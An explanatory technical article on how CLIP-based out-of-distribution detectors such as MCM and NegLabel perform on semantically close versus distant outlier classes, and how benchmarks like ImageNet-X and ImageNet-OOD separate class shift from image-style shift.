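# How CLIP-based outlier detectors fail on closely related classes, and how benchmarks hide or exaggerate it

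## What does a CLIP-based detector do, and what counts as near or far?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes that a model has labels for. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to some class on its list, so if the list has no boats, it labels a photograph of a boat as something else, such as an airplane or a car. An OOD detector adds a score to each prediction, and pictures that score too low go to a person or a fallback system instead of getting a label. The classes on the list are the in-distribution (ID) classes. A picture that shows none of them is an OOD image, or outlier.

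Since 2021, much of the research on this task has used CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model that gives matching pictures and texts similar vectors. With CLIP, a user can build a classifier from a list of class names, without collecting training images. Detectors built this way reject most outliers that have little in common with the listed classes, but they do much worse when an outlier resembles one of those classes, as a wolf resembles a dog.

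### From a picture and a list of names to a score

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, of 512 numbers in one widely used version. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. In each batch, the training procedure compares every picture with every text, raises the cosine similarity of the original pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

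To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a dalmatian" and passes it through the text encoder. For a picture $x$ and the sentence $t_i$ that holds the $i$-th of $K$ names, the similarity is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(t_i)\|}$$

where $I$ and $T$ are the two encoders. The name with the highest cosine is the predicted class. The simplest detection score reuses that same number, the maximum cosine similarity:

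$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i s_i(x)$$

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a variant, maximum concept matching (MCM), which has become a standard baseline. It first passes the cosines through a softmax, a function that turns $K$ numbers into $K$ positive shares that add up to 1, and then takes the largest share:

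$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest cosine dominates. The detector accepts the picture if its score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, which the user typically sets so that 95% of ID pictures pass.

In an invented example, the list of names is dalmatian, tabby cat and school bus. There are three pictures, one each of a dalmatian, a Great Pyrenees (a large white dog that is not on the list) and a plate of food.

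| Picture | Cosines with the three names | Maximum cosine | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.358 | 1.000 |
| Great Pyrenees | 0.27, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.351 | 0.999 |
| Plate of food | 0.19, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.334 | 0.422 |

Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1 unless they state otherwise. CLIP itself works with a far lower value. Radford and colleagues let the model learn its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, with a cap that keeps it from falling below 0.01. At a temperature of 1 the shares come out almost equal, and the scores look useless at first sight: for a list of 100 classes, Ming and colleagues put their threshold at about 0.011, when a perfectly even split would give 0.010. The small margin does no harm, because detection depends only on how the scores order the pictures. For differences between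 cosines as small as CLIP's, expanding the exponential gives, at a temperature of 1,

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 + s_{\max}(x) - \bar{s}(x)\bigr)$$

with $\bar{s}$ the average cosine over the whole list. MCM therefore ranks pictures by how far the best name stands above the average name, while the maximum cosine ranks them by the height of the best name alone.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

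Papers in this field report two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID pictures, so lower is better.

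For example, a detector might score five ID pictures at 0.92, 0.85, 0.77, 0.64 and 0.41, and five outliers at 0.80, 0.48, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.12. The ID pictures at 0.92 and 0.85 score higher than all five outliers, those at 0.77 and 0.64 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.41 scores higher than three. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of an ID picture and an outlier, which gives an AUROC of 84%. For FPR@95, accepting at least 95% of five ID pictures means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.41. Two of the five outliers, at 0.80 and 0.48, score above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%.

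FPR@95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID pictures. If the lowest ID score were 0.20 instead of 0.41, AUROC would fall from 84% to 76%, while FPR@95 would double to 80%. Papers also differ in which class they count as positive. Ming and colleagues use ID pictures, as in the calculation above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, uses outliers. Its FPR@95 is therefore the share of ID pictures that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. On the toy scores that share is 60%, because catching the outlier at 0.80 means rejecting three of the five ID pictures. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

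Ming and colleagues tested whether the softmax helps, using the class names of ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaging over four collections of outliers. At the 95% threshold, the maximum cosine let through 69.08% of outliers and MCM 42.74%. AUROC was 83.59% for the maximum cosine and 90.77% for MCM. The advantage disappears on short, specialised class lists. With the breeds of the Oxford-Pet collection as the list, the maximum cosine let through 0.14% of outliers and MCM 1.70%.

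The same paper gives a proof that softmax scaling cannot raise the false positive rate once the temperature exceeds a certain bound, provided that an outlier's cosines are nearly uniform across the list. For a 100-class list the bound is about 0.65, below the temperature in use, which is 1. But the calculation uses a threshold of 0.011 read off a histogram, and a reading of 0.0105 would raise the bound to about 1.25, so the measured improvement on the long list is better evidence than the theorem.

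### "Unknown" means absent from the list

For a conventional supervised classifier, an outlier usually belongs to a class the model never learned, because the model trained only on labelled pictures of its ID classes (unless it was pre-trained on a wider collection). For CLIP-based detection, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an outlier as a picture that belongs to none of the classes the user provides as text, whether or not CLIP's training data included pictures like it.

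CLIP was very likely trained on images of most of the "unknown" classes in the usual tests. Radford and colleagues gathered its training data with 500,000 search queries that covered every concept in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning and also supplies ImageNet's class labels. So when a detector accepts a Great Pyrenees as a dalmatian, CLIP's vectors may separate the two breeds well, but the detector has no "Great Pyrenees" label to compare the picture with. Adding that name to the detector's list of classes would make the same picture an ID image, with no change to the model.

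The earliest work with CLIP used this. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, as the ID list and drew outliers from the ten classes of its sister collection, CIFAR-10. With only the ID names, AUROC was 69.49%. Giving CLIP the ten outlier names as well, and scoring each picture by the total softmax share of the ID names, raised AUROC to 94.68%. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. The drawback is that someone has to know in advance what kinds of outliers will appear.

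Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, tried to do without that knowledge. Their method, ZOC, has a text generator that describes each test picture, and it adds the 35 likeliest words at every position of the description to the list as candidate unknown classes. The outlier score is the share that falls on the added words,

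$$S_{\mathrm{ZOC}}(x) = 1 - \sum_{y \in \text{ID names}} P(y \mid x)$$

ZOC can reject an outlier without generating the right word for it. In one of the ZOC paper's examples, it rejects a picture of a boat although the generated words do not include "boat". A generated word can also make an ID picture look like an outlier. For a picture of an espresso, which is a listed class, the generator produces "coffee", which draws the share away from the listed name. Ming and colleagues objected to this overlap, and MCM uses no extra names. MCM also needs no training images of the ID classes, which is what "zero-shot" means in this literature.

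The MCM formula was not entirely new. Esmaeilpour and colleagues had already used the largest softmax share from CLIP as a baseline, and ZOC beat it by 91.0% to 87.3% in average AUROC on five small-image benchmarks. But with a 20-class ImageNet list, Ming and colleagues found that MCM outperformed their strengthened version of ZOC on every set of outliers they tried. Whether extra names help seems to depend a good deal on the test. Later methods returned to the idea with large fixed sets of negative labels, which are names from outside the ID list that outliers can match instead.

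### Near and far outliers

Fort and colleagues credit Winkens and colleagues with introducing the distinction between near and far in 2020. A near-OOD image shows a class close in meaning to a listed one. The ImageNet example above, with dalmatian on the list and Great Pyrenees off it, comes from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025). A far-OOD image shows something distant from every listed class, such as a close-up of a bare surface pattern when the list is ImageNet-1K.

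These definitions are easy to apply to a list of ten classes but hard to apply to ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes cover so much that almost any object is related to one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped their ImageNet test sets by detector performance, labelling the sets on which detectors did badly as near and those on which they did well as far. This is practical, but it guarantees that "near" sets are harder, whether or not closeness in meaning is the cause. The labels also vary between authors. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists as near two sets that Zhang and colleagues count as far.

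### New classes and new image styles

An outlier can differ from the ID pictures in what it shows, in how it looks, or in both. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the usual formal definitions. Semantic shift is a change of classes: the test labels and the listed labels have no member in common. A photograph of a capacitor is a case of semantic shift for ImageNet-1K, which has no such class. In covariate shift the distribution of pictures changes while the correct label for any given picture stays the same,

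$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

When outliers are defined by class, a detector should still accept a photograph of an ostrich, one of the ImageNet-1K classes, after someone zooms in on it or blurs it, because it still shows an ostrich. Zhang and colleagues test this explicitly in what they call full-spectrum detection, where the detector has to accept listed classes in changed styles or quality and still reject new classes.

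Near and far describe distance in meaning only. A far outlier from a different photo collection usually differs in style too, so a detector can reject it for its style alone. AUROC does not measure whether style or class caused the rejection.

The line between the shifts also depends on what the classifier has learned. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, since that is enough to get every answer right. A cat is then a new class under the labels, but for this classifier it is effectively an unusual-looking animal.

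### The test sets

Most experiments take ImageNet-1K as the ID list and draw outliers from the collections below. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 21,000 classes correspond to entries in WordNet. Taking outliers from the remaining classes keeps the style of the pictures similar, since both collections were gathered through the same process. However, some of these "outliers" may show a listed class, a fault known as ID contamination. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to be free of such contamination and describe the set in *In or Out?* (2023).

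| Test set | Source and size | Intended difficulty against ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Subset of a collection of nature photographs | Far |
| Places | Subset of a collection of scene photographs | Far |
| Textures | Close-ups of surface patterns | Far |
| OpenImage-O | Hand-picked from the general photo collection Open Images | Far |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K | Hard: pictures that classifiers mislabel with high confidence |
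| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K classes | Near |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each image checked by hand | Near |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images in 637 ImageNet-21K classes, checked by hand | Not graded: built to isolate semantic shift |

According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ImageNet-O's pictures consistently lead models to confident wrong answers, so a low score on it partly reflects how its makers chose the pictures. To avoid ambiguous labels in ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues removed every class that WordNet files under "organism", along with others that overlapped too closely with listed classes. The set contains no unlisted dog breeds or bird species, so a detector could do well on it and still accept every Great Pyrenees as a dalmatian.

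## How much worse are these detectors on close classes than on distant ones?

With ImageNet-1K as the ID list, a typical CLIP-based detector scores about 25 points lower in AUROC when the outliers come from close classes instead of distant ones. Several teams have measured a drop of roughly this size. Ordinary supervised classifiers also do worse on close classes, and the evidence is mixed on whether CLIP does worse there than they do.

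### Nine detectors on pooled test sets

Noda and colleagues ran nine CLIP-based detectors with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names as the ID list. They pooled iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O into one distant set, and SSB-hard and NINCO into one close set. Five detectors need no ID pictures. The other four (CoOp, LoCoOp, NegPrompt and IDPrompt) are few-shot methods that learn their prompts from a few pictures of each ID class. All figures below are AUROC in percent, and the last column gives results on ImageNet-X, the team's own test set.

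| Detector | What it uses besides the ID names | Distant | Close | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPN-A | Learned "no" prompts | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 |
| NegPrompt | Negative prompts learned from 16 pictures per class | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 |
| NegLabel | WordNet words unlike the ID names | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 |
| EOE | Outlier names from a language model | 93.11 | 67.85 | 77.07 |
| LoCoOp | Prompts learned from 16 pictures per class, with background regions as outliers | 93.49 | 67.77 | 73.74 |
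| CoOp | Prompts learned from 16 pictures per class | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 |
| GL-MCM | Scores for regions of the picture | 92.08 | 67.43 | 75.36 |
| MCM | Nothing | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 |
| IDPrompt | Outlier prompts learned from 1 picture per class | 90.35 | 60.43 | 67.42 |
| Mean of the nine | | 92.58 | 69.40 | 74.97 |

Every detector does worse on the close set, and seven of the nine lose between 24 and 30 points. MCM scores a distant outlier above a random ID picture about 9 times in 100, and a close outlier about 36 times in 100. For NegLabel, the rate rises from about 5 in 100 to about 30 in 100.

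The distant set also hides differences between detectors. All nine score within 4.5 points of each other on it, while their scores on the close set span 22 points. NegLabel has the best score on distant outliers, but on close ones it is 12 points behind CLIPN-A.

CLIPN-A is the clear exception, with a drop of only 11 points. Independent confirmation of that figure would be useful. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) compared several of the same detectors in *COOkeD* but left CLIPN out because they could not reproduce its published results.

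The size of the drop also depends on how a team combines the test sets. When a team pools two sets of outliers, the AUROC on the pool is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of pictures. SSB-hard is about eight times as large as NINCO, so it accounts for 89% of the close score if both sets are used in full. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead gave the two sets equal weight and got 68.90% for MCM, against 63.72% in the table. Both figures are consistent with MCM scoring about 62% on SSB-hard and about 75% on NINCO, assuming that both teams used the same size of CLIP. MCM's drop is 22 points with equal weights and 27 with pooling.

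### ImageNet-X: outliers chosen by meaning

The "near" label on SSB-hard and NINCO is based on measured difficulty, so low scores on them partly reflect how the label was assigned. ImageNet-X avoids this problem because Noda and colleagues chose its outliers using WordNet, not detector performance.

They took the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and looked up the parent of each one, which is the next broader term in the hierarchy. The classes have 558 parents between them. The team then split the children of each parent in half, put one half on the ID list and made the other half outliers. After evening out the totals, they had 500 classes and 25,000 test pictures on each side. If a parent has four children, for example, the detector gets the names of two and has to reject pictures of the other two. All the pictures come from ImageNet-1K itself, which keeps differences in style small. (A companion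 set, ImageNet-FS-X, adds such differences on purpose.)

The nine detectors average 74.97% on ImageNet-X, nearly 18 points below their average on distant outliers. Choosing test sets that are hard for detectors therefore does not fully explain the drop.

Still, eight of the nine detectors do better on ImageNet-X than on the pooled close set, probably partly because a shorter ID list gives an outlier fewer chances of a good match. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues kept SSB-hard and NINCO as the close sets and cut the list from 1,000 ImageNet names to 200, which raised MCM's AUROC from 68.90% to 84.60%. Some of that gain probably came from leaving many outliers without a close class on the list. The same may be true of ImageNet-X. Its 1,000 classes fall under 558 parents, so at least 116 parents must have only one child, and some outliers probably have no sibling on the ID list.

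The order of the detectors changes as well. NegLabel ranks first on distant outliers and third on the pooled close set, but eighth on ImageNet-X. CLIPN-A is the only detector that scores lower on ImageNet-X than on the pooled close set, and NegPrompt overtakes it there. Which detector is best on close classes therefore depends on the close set used, but all nine detectors do worse on both close sets than on the distant one.

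### Larger and newer models

A larger CLIP model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested three models with ImageNet-1K as the ID list. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have networks of the same size, but ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches. ViT-L/14 has a larger network and uses even smaller patches.

| CLIP model | MCM, close | MCM, distant | NegLabel, close | NegLabel, distant |
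|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68.06 | 90.15 | 70.65 | 93.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.90 | 91.33 | 73.15 | 94.65 |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.28 | 91.45 | 77.89 | 94.77 |

From the first row to the last, MCM improves by about 5 points on close outliers and NegLabel by about 7, while both improve by just over 1 point on distant ones. With the largest model, MCM is still 18 points worse on close outliers than on distant ones, and NegLabel is 17 points worse.

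These figures agree well with a more recent audit. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 81.9% for MCM and 85.9% for NegLabel on the five ImageNet-1K test sets of OpenOOD v1.5, two of them close and three distant. Over the same five sets, the figures above imply 82.4% for MCM (from the ViT-B/16 row) and 86.1% for NegLabel.

The audit also shows how much the choice of test sets affects the share of outliers a detector lets through when it accepts 95% of ID pictures. MCM let through 42.7% on the four distant sets that earlier CLIP papers commonly used, and the same implementation let through 60.0% on the OpenOOD v1.5 mix. For NegLabel, the share rose from 26.0% to 46.2%. Some of that increase may come from changes in the distant sets, since the two suites share only iNaturalist and Textures.

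De la Jara and colleagues repeated their tests with two newer image-text models, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's PE-Core. Among detectors that use no outside word list, the lowest share of outliers accepted on ImageNet-1K was 53.1% with CLIP, 52.1% with PE-Core and 48.4% with SigLIP 2. These averages combine close and distant outliers, so they don't show the gap between the two, but they suggest that a newer model improves results only modestly on this benchmark.

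The audit also splits PE-Core's results by distance. With the maximum cosine as the score, the detector let through 30.77% of near outliers and 24.83% of far ones. This 6-point difference is small next to the ImageNet results, but it is an average over many ID collections, from ImageNet to pet breeds and handwritten digits. For most of these collections, the "near" outliers are still SSB-hard and NINCO, which are not especially close to a list of pet breeds, so the small difference doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem.

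### Are supervised classifiers better on close classes?

The answer depends on which detectors one compares. Simple CLIP scores are worse than a supervised classifier at detecting close outliers when the in-distribution list is the full ImageNet-1K, but a larger CLIP model, extra names or a shorter list can remove this disadvantage.

*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) was an early large comparison. It evaluated 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers and applied the same procedure to CLIP. The classifiers came from public collections as they stood in 2021, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, but it was among the first signs that CLIP's advantage might not extend to hard outliers.

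The outliers came from ImageNet-21K. The team removed the ImageNet-1K classes and their broader and narrower terms. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is an ImageNet-1K class. They also removed classes that share pictures with an ImageNet-1K class, such as "pool table" with "pool ball". By default they kept look-alike species, including the viceroy butterfly, which all the models they studied labelled as a monarch in more than half of its pictures.

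They then graded the remaining classes by difficulty, separately for each model:

1. For each outlier class $\bar{y}$, they took 150 pictures to estimate its difficulty and kept 50 others for the test.
2. They ran the model $f$ on the 150 pictures, a set written $c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}$, and averaged its confidence $\kappa$. For CLIP, the confidence was the maximum cosine. The average is the severity score of the class:

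$$s(\bar{y} \mid f, \kappa) = \frac{1}{|c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}|}\sum_{x \in c_{\text{est}}^{\bar y}} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

3. They sorted the classes from the lowest score to the highest. A high score means that the model is confident about pictures it should reject.
4. They slid a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time, so that each position of the window gave one group.
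5. From these groups they picked the ones at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. That makes eleven severity levels, numbered 0 to 10. They measured AUROC at each level with the 50 test pictures per class.

Every model's AUROC fell from level 0 to level 10, where it was close to chance. This is expected, because the procedure sorts the classes by the model's own mistakes. Averaged over all levels, the best CLIP model had a higher AUROC than 96% of the other models, but its lead shrank as the levels got harder, and at level 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues also compared three models with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. The CLIP version was ahead up to level 6, by a wide margin on the easiest levels, and behind the other two from there on.

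Because the levels are tailored to each model, level 10 for CLIP contains different classes from level 10 for another model. The team argues that a comparison at this level is still fair. Suppose a supervised model $A$ has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes $Z$ than CLIP has on its own hardest classes $K$. No other group of 1,000 classes is harder for $A$ than $Z$, so $A$ does at least as well on $K$ as on $Z$:

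$$\text{AUROC}(A, K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A, Z) > \text{AUROC}(\text{CLIP}, K)$$

Model $A$ therefore beats CLIP on CLIP's hardest classes. However, the procedure picks the hardest classes by average confidence, and these may not be the ones with the lowest AUROC. For example, if all ID pictures score 0.50, the detector perfectly separates an outlier class whose pictures all score 0.45, even though that class has a high average. Another class, with half its pictures at 0.60 and half at 0, averages only 0.30 but has an AUROC of 50%. This means the argument is not a proof, though it is probably a fair approximation for groups of 1,000 classes.

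A hard class in this framework is not necessarily close in meaning to a listed one. Most outlier classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one model, so difficulty varied widely between models. The result suggests that CLIP loses its advantage on the outliers that are hardest for it to detect, but not necessarily on all close classes.

Fixed test sets allow a more direct comparison. The table below compares the CLIP detectors with four detectors that use a ResNet-50 classifier trained on labelled ImageNet-1K pictures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the CLIP detectors and took the ResNet-50 figures from the public OpenOOD leaderboard. MSP scores a picture by its largest softmax share, much like MCM, but uses a trained classifier in place of class names. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training pictures, and ASH and SCALE adjust the network's internal activations before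 scoring.

| Model and detector | Close | Distant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, MCM | 68.90 | 91.33 | 22.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, NegLabel | 77.89 | 94.77 | 16.88 |
| ResNet-50, MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 |
| ResNet-50, KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.08 |
| ResNet-50, ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.57 |
| ResNet-50, SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 | 15.17 |

With the simplest scores, MCM for CLIP and MSP for the supervised network, CLIP is 6 points better on distant outliers and 7 points worse on close ones. But supervised detectors also do worse on close outliers than on distant ones, and for KNN and ASH this gap is about as large as for CLIP with NegLabel. The ranking also depends on the choice of CLIP detector. Zhang and colleagues report results on close outliers for 19 post-hoc detectors, which need no retraining of the network, on the ResNet-50. Fifteen of them beat MCM with ViT-B/16, but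 only ASH beats NegLabel with ViT-L/14.

The leaderboard also lists CombOOD at 95.22% on close outliers, which would put it far ahead of every other detector. This score is best treated with caution, since CombOOD does worse on distant outliers (90.24%) and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had to leave it out of their own further tests because of implementation problems.

A ResNet-50 and a ViT-L/14 differ in size and architecture as well as in training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of CLIP's training. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues compared three models with the same ViT-Base architecture: zero-shot CLIP, a supervised ImageNet classifier, and DINOv2, which is trained on pictures without captions or labels. DINOv2 cannot classify from class names, so they added a linear probe, a single layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures while the rest of the network stays fixed.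 CLIP was much better than the supervised model on far outliers, but the results on near outliers were mixed, and the team drew no conclusion from them. DINOv2 with the probe beat the supervised model on both near and far outliers. Large-scale pre-training can therefore help with close classes, at least when the model is also trained on labelled pictures of the ID classes.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested whether labelled images help CLIP in the same way by comparing a linear probe trained on CLIP ViT-B/16 with zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet-18, a small supervised classifier. They used each model's highest softmax probability as its outlier score, with NINCO for close outliers and iNaturalist for distant ones.

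| Model | ID pictures classified correctly | AUROC, NINCO | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.23% | 77.66 | 87.06 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 74.61% | 76.92 | 89.07 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.01% | 75.06 | 88.54 |
| All three combined | 77.26% | 82.22 | 93.01 |

The supervised model leads on NINCO, as the claim predicts, but by less than 3 points. The probe closes most of that gap but still does not beat the much smaller ResNet-18. Scoring the average of the three models' class probabilities adds 4.6 points to the best single score on NINCO, so the models must make some of their mistakes on different pictures.

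On the shorter ImageNet-200 list, the small deficit nearly disappears. MCM with ViT-B/16 reaches 84.60% on the close sets without labelled pictures, while a ResNet-18 trained on the 200 classes reaches 83.34% with MSP and 84.84% with SCALE.

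## Do the benchmarks test new classes or new image styles?

The usual distant test sets contain both new classes and new image styles, so a high AUROC on them does not show which change the detector picked up. In experiments that separate the two, supervised detectors react strongly to image style. For CLIP-based detectors, mixing in new styles lowers AUROC by about 5.5 points, while they score nearly 18 points lower on the close classes of ImageNet-X than on the distant sets.

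If every ID picture were sharp and every outlier blurry, a score that measured only sharpness would reach an AUROC of 100%. Yet it would accept any sharp picture of an unknown class and reject a blurry picture of a known class, such as a dalmatian. Real test sets are less extreme, but the distant outliers come from other photo collections, while SSB-hard, the larger of the two close sets, comes from ImageNet-21K, like the ID pictures. Comparing close with distant outliers therefore changes style as well as closeness, so some of the 25-point drop could come from style.

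### How ImageNet-OOD keeps style constant

Yang and colleagues drew ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K as well. The harder task was finding classes that really lie outside the ID list. They narrowed down the candidates in five steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, a listed class.
2. They removed the classes under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday categories. Pictures labelled "herbivore" can show cattle, which the team counts as a listed class, but WordNet does not link the two terms, so the first rule misses the overlap. This left 5,074 classes.
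3. Comparing all of these with all 1,000 listed classes would have taken about five million checks. The team therefore kept only siblings of listed classes, meaning classes with the same direct parent. The siblings of "microwave", for example, include food processor, hot plate and oven. That left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs, from which they picked 1,000 classes that they could tell apart from their listed siblings. Violas and violins fail this test, because people can hardly distinguish them unless they see them side by side.
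4. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as a variety of a listed class.
5. They inspected the 1,000 remaining pictures that a ResNet-50 placed closest to ImageNet-1K, and discarded classes and pictures they could not distinguish from listed ones. "Aqualung" went at this stage, because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a listed class.

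The manual selection took 20 hours, and a final review of the pictures took another 6.

This filtering makes the set cleaner but also less near, since it removes look-alike instruments and almost all living things. The set is not a far one, though. Every candidate in step 3 was a sibling of a listed class, and food processor is among the final 637. (The filter on organisms also missed a few classes: the published list includes nurse and astronaut, and WordNet counts people as organisms.)

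### Supervised detectors react to style

Yang and colleagues then used ImageNet-R to test how much detectors respond to style alone. It contains 30,000 drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. Because these classes are not new, a detector of new classes should accept the images.

The team split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, so that the pictures in a group had a similar distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture. They measured distance with a separate network that had learned from unlabelled pictures outside ImageNet. They then scored each group with detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier and fitted a line for each collection:

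$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{distance}$$

For the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's raw outputs into one number, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. So at equal distance, the detector was more likely to reject a drawing of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one. The intervals were also separate for ViM, which checks whether a picture's features fit the main patterns in the training data, and for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. They overlapped for MSP, the plain softmax baseline. These intervals only compare the fitted lines at distance zero, and the two lines can have different slopes. But for energy and ViM, the lines stay clearly apart over the plotted range.

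A single picture of an ostrich shows the same effect. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the original picture above 99% of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. The classifier was still 98% confident that a zoomed-in version showed an ostrich, and MSP still scored that version above 95.3% of the outliers. But energy scored it above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above only about 61%.

The pattern also holds across whole collections of pictures. The next table shows the percentage of correctly classified pictures of listed classes that each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet-1K pictures with added blur, noise and other damage.

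| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
| Max-Logit (largest raw output) | 17.8 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 83.1 | 92.3 |

With ViM, a user would lose 22% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs and 85% of the correctly classified damaged ones.

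Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argue that AUROC should be 50% on any test set, because an untrained network has learned no classes. Instead, the detectors flagged blurred pictures as outliers and tended to accept noisy pictures and pictures from ImageNet-R. One could object that 50% may be the wrong expectation for blurred pictures, since even random filters respond to blur. More usefully, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD did stay near 50%, which suggests that it differs little from ImageNet-1K in low-level image statistics.

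### Gains that disappear when style is constant

If part of the newer detectors' advantage comes from image style, that advantage should shrink on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues tested this with 13 convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROC in percent. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of ImageNet-1K classes and the outliers are ImageNet-OOD photographs.

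| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats the softmax baseline by 4.3 points and ASH-B, a version of ASH, beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only matches the baseline and ASH-B falls 0.3 points below it. The largest gain there is 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine, which here compares an image with the supervised network's class weights and does not use CLIP. All nine detectors score below 50% in the last column, so they are more likely to reject a sketch of a known class than a photograph of an unknown one.

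Yang and colleagues also looked at the pictures on which the newer detectors and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to reject pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures with text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of the texture-like pictures.

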